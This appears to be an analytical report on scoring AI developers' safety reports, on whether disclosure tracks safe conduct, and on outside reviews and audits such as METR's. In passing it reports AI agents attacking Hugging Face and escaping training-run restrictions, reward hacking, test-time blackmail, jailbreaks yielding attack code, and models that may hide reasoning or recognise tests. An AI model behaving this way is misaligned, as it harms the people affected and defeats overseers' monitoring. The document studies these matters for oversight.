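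Stelling and colleagues also have criteria that a company can meet in either of two ways. The scorers take the higher of the two marks, so a company that doesn't test a model rigorously itself can earn full marks by hiring outsiders who do. Without this rule, a company would lose marks for choosing one good method over another.

Withheld items are harder to score fairly. Suppose a report publishes 15 of 20 items and withholds five because they could help an attacker. It gets 75% if the scorer treats the five as missing, and 100% if the scorer excludes them or accepts an outsider's attestation that they are adequate. Excluding them without attestation is the worst option, since a company could then raise its score by declaring its weakest tests too dangerous to publish.

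Solozobov gives no credit for evidence that outsiders can't inspect, but he labels it differently from evidence that doesn't exist. A safety report could use the same label for withheld items. The company would still lose the points unless it obtained an attestation, but readers could tell whether it had withheld the work or never done it. Mamirov and colleagues can't make that distinction, because they use only public sources.

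### Who gives the marks

For SaferAI's rating, one researcher scored three of the four parts, a second scored governance, and two more checked all the results. They gave 780 marks, one for each of 65 criteria at each of 12 companies, and published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. A reader who disagrees with a mark can look up the quotation it rests on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index similarly shows the evidence for its scores. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, prints the score for data acquisition next to the passage from the Claude 4 system card on which it is based.

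Scorers may have ties to the companies they score. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and others can check the published reasons for favouritism, but it would have been better if someone without that connection had scored G42.

They also kept revising the marks until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but it doesn't show how often two people reading the same framework would initially have given different marks. The Index team did publish its initial rate of agreement, 89.4%, but some agreement would be expected by chance. If two people guessed, each awarding a point about 31% of the time (roughly the average before companies replied), they would agree on 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57% of items. The researchers therefore got about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a measure called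 Cohen's kappa.

At that rate, two scorers disagree on 10 or 11 of the 100 indicators for a typical company, and they settle these cases by discussion. Small gaps between companies' final scores therefore mean very little. Google and Amazon, for example, differed by only two points, so settling a few cases differently could have reversed their order.

Agreement between reviewers also depends on the task. For *Evaluation Cards*, two reviewers sorted 730 recommendations from research papers into categories and reached a kappa of 0.865 or more. Sorting recommendations is probably easier than judging whether a company has disclosed enough.

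Letting companies reply before publication can change their scores a good deal, as with the rise of almost ten points in the 2025 Index. A scorer could publish the marks from before and after the reply, so that readers can see how much was public before the scorer prompted the company.

### Scoring by language model

Human scoring is slow, and a new report can come out before the scorers finish the last one. Mamirov and colleagues automated the whole process. For each item, their software searches the web, passes what it finds to three language models and records the mark that most of them choose. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

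The three models' marks aren't compared with those of human readers, so their error rate is unknown. A majority vote is more accurate than a single model's answer only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model answers a yes/no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of cases. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

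Shared mistakes are likely here because all three models read the same search results. If the search misses an appendix on cyber risk, they will all mark the item absent, and the company will lose five points for something it published. A search can also return a page about an older version of the company's model. Models' bias towards their own family is also a problem when the company being scored made one of the scorers.

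A fairly small human check would reveal much of this. If people reviewed 200 randomly chosen marks and found 20 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. The reviewers would have to search for documents themselves, or they would repeat any mistakes in the original search.

Solozobov's software checks whether fields in a structured record are filled in, without using a language model, and it produces the same result every time. He cites a 2025 study in which the best model scored only 11% on a benchmark of finding errors in agents' records. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is a poor guide to current ones, but a fixed rule is still easier to check. Fixed rules only work on structured records, though, and safety reports are mostly prose. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers also publish their main facts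 as JSON, a standard format that software can read. Fixed rules could then check that the model version and the number of questions are given, and people could concentrate on whether the explanations are adequate.

### Counting pages and releases

The simplest measure of a report is its length. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5, published in June 2024, and more than 200 in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. An increase that large almost certainly means Anthropic now reports on more subjects. Smaller differences between companies are much less informative.

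Page counts also depend on layout. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the length of several companies' cards. One card existed only as a web page, so the institute used the browser's print version and got 14.5 pages, but a different font size or screen setting could have changed that number. Length can also change after publication, as it did when OpenAI added appendices to the Astra card. Anyone who quotes a page count should therefore take it from the document itself, not from figures online, and state the version.

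The institute also counted pages by subject. OpenAI's joint card for o3 and o4-mini had 31.5 pages, 16 of them on severe risks, while the 14.5-page card had one page on them. These counts are more useful than the total because they show where a company put its effort. But a long section can still be hard to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that the card overstates how far outsiders can verify its claims and understates how serious some declines in safety were. It also finds that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google on two subjects, one of them the contamination of training data. A company can evidently disclose more than its rivals and still draw conclusions that its evidence doesn't support.

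Another crude measure is whether a company has published anything at all. The research firm SemiAnalysis applied a stricter version to 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, it found a safety result for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), and the result was available by launch in nine (1.1%). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably disclosed something less specific.

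SemiAnalysis did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which says in a public document that it evaluates the safety of its models and attacks them to find weaknesses. That description can't be matched to a particular release, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a specific model is safe.

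The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis included 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not extend a result for a company's main model to its other sizes and versions. A company that publishes thorough tests of its largest model but none for the seven smaller versions it also releases would score 12.5%, while a company that releases a single model with one weak test would score 100%. SemiAnalysis therefore warns against ranking companies by these percentages. It gives no comparable figure for American developers, whose many small and research models might also lower their share.

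The count covers only what the companies published, and some may have run tests in private. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks. That finding depends much less on the counting rules, because a single counterexample would disprove it.

Two companies may both publish results that can't be compared. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare four companies' releases from early September and found that developers often test different things, and that those who use the same benchmark may choose different versions, tools or settings. A presence count, which checks only whether results were published, would give all of these reports the same mark.

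### Writing to the rubric

Companies that know how a score works can write their reports to raise it. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers could concentrate on the heavily weighted safety parts and neglect the rest. They say that a mention earns less than detail, but they don't publish how much it earns. If a vague mention earned half credit, a company could collect 22.5 points with one weak sentence on each of the 14 safety items, more than three times what it would get for a full account of its training dataset.

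They propose three defences. The first is to reward specific methods, results and limitations, which take more work to invent than a general statement. The second is to have several language models judge the quality of the text. This is weaker, since a fluent, detailed paragraph about a poor test may persuade all of them. The third is to compare companies with one another and over time, which would expose a company that inflated its score while its rivals didn't, but wouldn't help if they all learned the same tricks.

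A team can also change its criteria regularly, as the Index team did in 2025. This gives companies less time to adapt but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Stelling and colleagues prefer to keep their method fixed so that they can track each company's progress, which gives companies longer to learn what earns marks.

Scores based on promises can also reward commitments that companies don't keep. Stelling and colleagues warn that a public rating may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. A rating of frameworks gives credit for the promise, and a rating of model cards might leave out a model that has no card. Scorers could check each promise against the company's next release and publish any failures beside the score.

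A cap on key items also makes this kind of writing less rewarding, because a company can't compensate for a missing test with polished text elsewhere. But a rubric that relies on published documents can't detect a detailed false statement. For example, Stelling and colleagues can check whether a company has set a danger threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model. Checking that would take internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

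## Whether better reports go with safer conduct

People who look up a completeness score often want to know whether the company takes care with its models, which the score doesn't measure. Customers and regulators mostly can't observe a developer's internal practices, so they treat a good system card as a sign of good practice, which is reasonable only if companies that report well also behave well.

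### Reasons to expect a link and reasons to doubt it

A detailed account of a test is good evidence that the company ran it, unless the company invented the results. OpenAI, for example, could describe Astra's browser attack only because its experts had watched Astra build it.

Careful companies may also be better at both acting safely and reporting on it. A developer with a large safety team has people to run the tests and describe them. In that case a good report is a sign of care but doesn't cause it, and a law requiring longer reports wouldn't make a careless company more careful.

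Publication may also change behaviour. Managers have a reason to fix a problem before release if they know that journalists, rivals and regulators will read about it. The Future of Life Institute hopes that the grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) will create "reputational pressure" of this kind. Compulsory reports would make companies safer if publication works this way, but not if good reports are only a result of good practice.

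On the other side, companies write the reports on which others judge them, usually when a release is already planned.

A company may also disclose a weakness instead of fixing it and release the model anyway. Readers may give it more credit for its candour than they would have given it for fixing the weakness quietly.

Finally, a company that discloses more also exposes more of its faults to criticism. OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies in the Index to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. It indicated that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use by its own staff. The Institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. A company that did the same thing but didn't disclose it would have avoided this criticism.

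### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Index is the most direct attempt to grade what companies do. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and outside benchmarks. They also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each chose how to weight the indicators. The Institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

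| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D | F | C- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | C- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D | D- | F | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | D- | F (0.47) |
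| Mistral | D- | F | F | F (0.33) |

Companies with better grades for information sharing also tend to have better grades for risk assessment. The three companies with the best grades for sharing also have the best for assessment, Meta has the same grade in both, and the other five do badly in both. When the letters are converted to numbers on the Institute's scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, the correlation between the two sets of grades is about 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

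This number is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the same small panel graded both domains, largely from the same public documents. The risk assessment domain is supposed to cover the tests that companies ran, but the reviewers learned about those tests mainly from system cards and the survey. A company that tested its models very well but published nothing would therefore probably get an F. One of the domain's six indicators also grades how openly a company describes its elicitation, which is a form of disclosure.

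The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's announcement of the previous edition of its ranking, attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to "limited disclosure". xAI's fall from fourth to seventh in 2026 may have a similar cause, since the company didn't return the survey this time.

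The information-sharing column also isn't a grade for safety reports, because its ten indicators cover matters such as whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, signs voluntary codes, supports regulation and answers the Institute's own survey. The quality of a company's system cards affects the risk assessment grade more. Both columns therefore largely measure openness, and a match between them is weak evidence about conduct.

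The grades for current harms are a better test, because they draw partly on benchmarks that outsiders ran and on publicly reported incidents. Their correlation with information sharing is about 0.79 for all nine companies but about 0.28 for the six below the leaders. Meta shares more information than Z.ai and Alibaba but has a lower grade for current harms. Six companies are too few to show that the link is absent. Incidents also depend on how many people use a product, so a company with a very popular chatbot will face more lawsuits than an equally careful one with few customers.

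Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has campaigned for years for stronger action against extreme AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add their own safety controls. This objection has some force for benchmark scores, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework.

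### Studies of kept promises

A better way to study conduct is to check whether companies kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The promises included testing models for dangers, protecting their files from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes/no indicators, and two people scored each company separately. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion.

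The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six were the companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. This looks like evidence that the companies known for publishing a lot about safety also keep their commitments.

However, Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and just one of the eight promises was about publishing. A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored the same as one that broke it. The average score for the security of model files was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, but some of them may not want to reveal their security measures to thieves. The study also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting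 children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

General openness seems to be a poor guide to these scores. IBM scored far above OpenAI on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index but well below it, at 53%, on the White House promises. Anthropic, Google and Amazon scored between the two on both. The studies cover different years and subjects, and IBM's promises may have suited its business less well. Still, a company can disclose a lot about its training data and much less about how it keeps its safety promises.

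More recent promises are harder to check. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments in companies' safety frameworks so vague that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks are limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists. A detailed framework helps even if the company's conduct is no better, because outsiders can more easily tell when the company breaks a precise commitment.

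### What staff and outside testers add

Company staff know things that aren't in any document. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, which required the company to slow down if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes his later explanation of why Anthropic gave up that rule. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

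He was defending the decision to drop the rule, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure, and outsiders can't check his view that the judgements were sound. But his account shows how a report can become less honest as its consequences become more serious. If a finding of danger obliges a company to stop work, the people who write the report have a strong reason to avoid it.

The Index's reviewers also compared companies' whistleblower protection policies with what had happened to employees who spoke up. They found that the two did not match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. The contrast was sharpest at Meta, which had a reasonable policy but enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. These judgements rest partly on press reports and allegations, but the reviewers didn't have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

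Independent tests of finished models give mixed evidence on whether better reports go with safer conduct. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a 17-benchmark tracker run by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, although the Institute's reviewers had given Google the same grades as OpenAI for information sharing and risk assessment.

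Two Google models ranked highest on a different benchmark, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Flash isn't Google's strongest model, so the choice of model may explain part of the gap in reward hacking. But customers evidently can't use a company's grade for openness to work out which weaknesses its models have.

Published rules make it much easier to check whether models behave as their developers intend. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested models against the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. The researchers split Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and used an AI agent to pressure the models over many turns of conversation. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to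 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers can't tell from outside whether the improvement came from training on the documents, from general progress, or from newer models learning to recognise a test.

An early write-up of the same work shows how a system card can be accurate and still reassure readers too much. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. The researchers questioned the same model for longer and got it to write working attack code for industrial systems. Anthropic's system cards also reported substantial progress on an earlier test in which models resorted to blackmail, but its own researchers still found concerning behaviour when they tried a wider range of simulated situations. In both cases the reported figures were probably right for the test, but the test covered only a small part of what the model might do.

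### Reports compared with later events

OpenAI's internal safeguards allow the fullest comparison between reporting and conduct. The Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. It stopped collecting evidence the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack would have surprised a reader who relied on the grade. OpenAI's admission that its staff used models widely before outsiders finished testing them didn't predict the attack, but it was a better warning than the grade because it showed that risks inside the company were the least examined part of its work.

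After the attack, OpenAI published the Astra card, which listed the company's protections for internal use. Another agent later escaped the internet restrictions on a training run, and METR and Redwood Research reportedly found vulnerabilities. Neither shows that anything in the card was false, because the card didn't claim that the protections were complete, and it covered the use of a finished model, not training. Readers could learn which safeguards existed, but not how well they would withstand an attack.

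The second comparison concerns a report that arrived late. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini models reason for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when a model's performance improves materially. When the Midas Project, which monitors companies' safety policies, asked about them, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run more tests and that these confirmed the release was safe. A week after the update, it published a card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher concludes that Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro for seven days without a published evaluation.

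When the card appeared, it was fairly reassuring. According to the Institute's summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the early-warning threshold for hacking in Google's framework but not the critical level, and it did worse on these tests with Deep Think on. In biology, it was below both thresholds. So Google may well have done the testing and been right about the result. The harm was that nobody outside Google could know this during the week, and that Google's explanation seems to have been wrong.

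In two more of Gallagher's cases, the companies' own publications exposed them. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, disagreed with that reading. The disclosure let critics find the problem but didn't stop the release.

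In August 2025 xAI set a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could object only because both the rule and the score were public. If xAI had published a vague rule, as many companies do, nobody could have shown that the company broke it. The four cases show that a company's record of exposed failures depends partly on how much it publishes. They can't show how often companies keep their promises, because the Midas Project looks for violations.

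Companies also can't report some facts because they don't know them. Anthropic had the best grade for information sharing, but the reviewers criticised it over a reported link between its models and an American strike on a school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system.

### Thin, missing and detailed reports

What a reader can infer from a report depends on how often careful and careless companies produce one like it. Suppose that half of 100 developers are careful and that they publish as follows:

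| Report | Careful developers | Careless developers | Chance that a developer with this report is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Thin | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| None | 5 | 20 | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but the method applies to real reports. A missing report is a bad sign in this example only because most careful developers publish something. If only 10 of the 50 careful developers and 3 of the 50 careless ones published anything, 40 careful and 47 careless developers would have no report. A developer without a report would then have a 46% chance of being careful, only slightly below the 50% chance before checking for one.

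For many AI products the second situation is closer to the truth. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, only four of which have their own system card. For 25 of the 30, the developers disclose no results from internal safety tests. A missing card for an ordinary agent therefore does little to distinguish its developer from others. A missing card from OpenAI or Google would be much more informative, because those companies normally publish one and have promised to do so. Where a law requires the report, its absence is also evidence of a violation.

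Without a report, outsiders have no basis for trusting a model beyond the company's word. But the company may still have tested the model, as Google's week of silence suggests.

A thin report is harder to interpret, because it may describe all the work the company did or only a little of it. For example, Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 gives the model's score of 43.2% on a benchmark for finding software flaws. It presents the score as a measure of ability and doesn't discuss whether the same skill could help an attacker, so a reader can't tell whether anyone at Z.ai considered the danger. The best response to a thin report is usually to ask the company for a particular missing fact, since its answer would help show whether the testing was poor or the report was just brief.

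A detailed report is strong evidence that the company tested its model, moderate evidence that it has competent safety staff, and weak evidence that managers acted on the results. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), which examines eight release documents and related policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, observes that the evidence most important to the release decision may stay inside the company even when the public document is extensive. Detail is useful mainly because it gives readers a chance to find contradictions. A shorter report on GPT-5.3-Codex could have left out the admission on page 29, and OpenAI would have looked more careful.

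If every developer has to publish a safety report, having one will no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Readers will have to look at the depth of the reports, which laws such as California's SB 53 barely regulate. Compulsory reporting could therefore make reports a worse sign of care even if it made every company slightly more careful.

### Whether publication changes conduct

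There is good evidence that public scores change what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, prompted companies to release new information in both 2024 and 2025. There is much less evidence that they change how companies otherwise behave. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, but he has an interest in saying so and gave no example.

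Some evidence points the other way. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain levels of danger. The companies did this publicly, and mostly while the Institute was grading them. They might have gone further without the Institute's AI Safety Index, but publication clearly put less pressure on them than competitors did.

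### A study that could settle the question

The existing studies can't separate conduct from disclosure because they measure both from the same documents. In a better study, researchers would grade each safety report when it came out, without knowing anything else about the company, and then measure conduct from sources the company doesn't control. METR has had the necessary access at four companies, but it avoided comparing them in public.

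The most informative measure would be the share of a report's claims that are true. A regulator could choose releases at random and send inspectors or auditors into the companies to check a sample of claims, such as that a filter was running or that staff had finished a test before the release decision. If detailed reports go with careful conduct, a larger share of their claims should be true than in thin reports. To distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 70% by the usual statistical standards, inspectors would need to check about 60 claims from detailed reports and 60 from thin ones. In practice they would need more, because claims by the same company tend to be true or false together.

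Inspectors should also check things the reports leave out. Otherwise a company could score perfectly by making only claims it was sure would hold up. The study would have to adjust incident counts for how much people use each model. It would also have to learn about incidents through compulsory reports to a government body, so that a company didn't look worse because it was more honest.

Even this would show only that good reports and good conduct go together, not that one causes the other. To test causation, researchers would need to compare companies before and after a reporting duty began. California's law offers a possible comparison, because only developers above its revenue threshold must summarise their risk assessments. But very few frontier developers are close to that threshold on either side, and the large ones were already publishing most of what the law requires. A regulator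 would learn more by phasing in a stricter duty and choosing the order of companies by lot. With perhaps a dozen companies, though, detecting anything but a large effect would take several years of releases.

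## Whether outsiders can verify what a report says

Outsiders can easily check some claims in a safety report but need the company's help to check others. Anyone can rerun a published benchmark on a released model. But when OpenAI reports how often a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra, an outsider needs the company's records to confirm the number, and would also have to test the monitor to learn how much misbehaviour it missed.

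### What it takes to check a claim

| What the outsider must do | Example of a claim | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a public test | The model scored 60% on a published benchmark | The model may have seen the questions in training |
| Run a private test with access to the model | The model refuses 97% of dangerous requests | The company may supply a different version from the one it releases |
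| Read internal records | A monitor flagged 34 cases of misbehaviour | The company may choose which records to show |
| Interview staff | The safety team had enough time and nobody overruled it | Staff may fear for their jobs, or may not know |
| Work inside the company continuously | The safeguards on internal use worked throughout the year | A small team sees only part of the company |

Most outside testers can run private tests on a model but learn little else about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

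They define three levels by combining these with the information and time a tester gets. AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2 is for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 is for a very large one or for a release that depends on the results of outside testing. The levels are meant to give a meaning to "appropriate" access, which the EU's Code of Practice requires but doesn't explain.

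Giving outside testers more access to a model makes it easier to find hidden dangers and dismiss false alarms. It also creates a security risk, because a tester who can switch off the model's filters learns things that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. Testers often lack time as well as access. In 2025 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

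Like METR, Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Many risks also depend as much on a company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

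### Review, attestation, audit and certification

These four words promise different things, and companies benefit when readers confuse them.

A reviewer reads the company's argument and gives an opinion on it. A favorable opinion means that a competent outsider found the reasoning sound, given what the company showed them, but it doesn't establish that the evidence was genuine or complete.

An attestation covers one claim. For example, an attestation that the withheld questions in a biology test are difficult does not verify the model's score on them.

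An auditor examines a company against stated criteria and has some freedom to choose what to inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors with deep access to non-public information, who would both verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. A clean audit shows that the company met the criteria, as far as the auditor could tell.

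A certificate shows that an organisation met a standard when the certifier examined it, so it is only as informative as the standard. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for instance, doesn't confirm the results in its system cards.

In 2025 Aidan Homewood of GovAI and several colleagues proposed a narrower check, the third-party compliance review, in which an independent party assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. Such a reviewer would have had to decide whether OpenAI read its framework correctly when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a question outsiders could only argue about at the time.

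### Two reviews by METR

Two reviews that METR published in October 2025 show how much an outsider can establish this way. The larger one covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR read the report without redactions, put questions to Anthropic and graded 16 of the report's claims. It agreed with 14, including the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and mostly agreed with the other two.

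Those two were that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. METR thought the model might behave badly almost by instinct, without writing anything revealing in its reasoning. It might also recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring than they looked. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

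A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing down bad intentions without losing them. Anthropic first told METR that it had done this only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the extent may not have been negligible. An attentive reviewer can evidently catch an honest mistake, but Anthropic probably would not have corrected this one if METR had not asked for details.

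METR had fewer ways to catch a dishonest answer. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's written answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed one volunteer, whose account broadly matched the answers. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It took many other answers on good faith and acknowledged that its methods wouldn't work against a developer determined to game the review.

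METR also checked the redactions and found them small, correctly marked and justified by the reasons Anthropic gave. The only redacted details material to METR's assessment were those about computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and Anthropic added a summary of them at METR's suggestion. Readers can't check redactions themselves, so this check may be the most useful thing a reviewer offers them.

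A review like this also involves some back-and-forth with the company. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists 3 and 9, mainly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the report but hid how good it was before METR's feedback. For Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed two drafts and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed.

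The other review concerned gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had fine-tuned it to bring out dangerous abilities and learn what a malicious person could achieve. METR (2025) examined the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as implemented, including five of the urgent ones, and one more as partly addressed.

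Some of this advice improved the evidence. OpenAI fixed a test on laboratory protocols that had overestimated performance, then reran every model. But the review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. OpenAI also didn't disclose the scores at which it would classify a model as High in biology and chemistry. It said it had registered thresholds internally, but METR saw neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. The Astra card, published almost a year later, gives a threshold for each of its four biology tests.

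METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a passage that compared the published paper with an earlier draft, though METR says no conclusion changed.

### Grading how far to trust an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a brief review from a thorough investigation. AALs describe how much confidence an audit deserves, unlike Charnock and colleagues' similarly named levels, which describe what a tester is allowed to see.

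| Level | Length | Typical access | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model with filters on or off, some internal information, written statements from the company | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across several teams | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, freedom to examine any concern | Not yet |
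| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. Audits at these levels can catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. On this scale, METR's review of the sabotage report was close to AAL-1. The review took about ten weeks and relied heavily on Anthropic's written answers, although METR also read unredacted documents of the kind expected at AAL-2.

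At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests. Suppose a company has run 100 tests and misreported five. An auditor who reruns ten at random has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five, and rerunning 30 raises the chance to 84%. If the company picks the sample, it could leave out all five, even from a sample of 30.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's conclusion is true of one part of a company but not of the whole. An auditor may approve the public product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or test a filter that the company later loosens. They therefore want audits to cover the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, since unexplained use of computing power could point to an undisclosed project. They also want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse when one no longer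 holds.

### Rules for the evaluators

An audit grade is of little use if the auditor isn't independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the particular features of the system they are testing. It also covers conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its own analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information.

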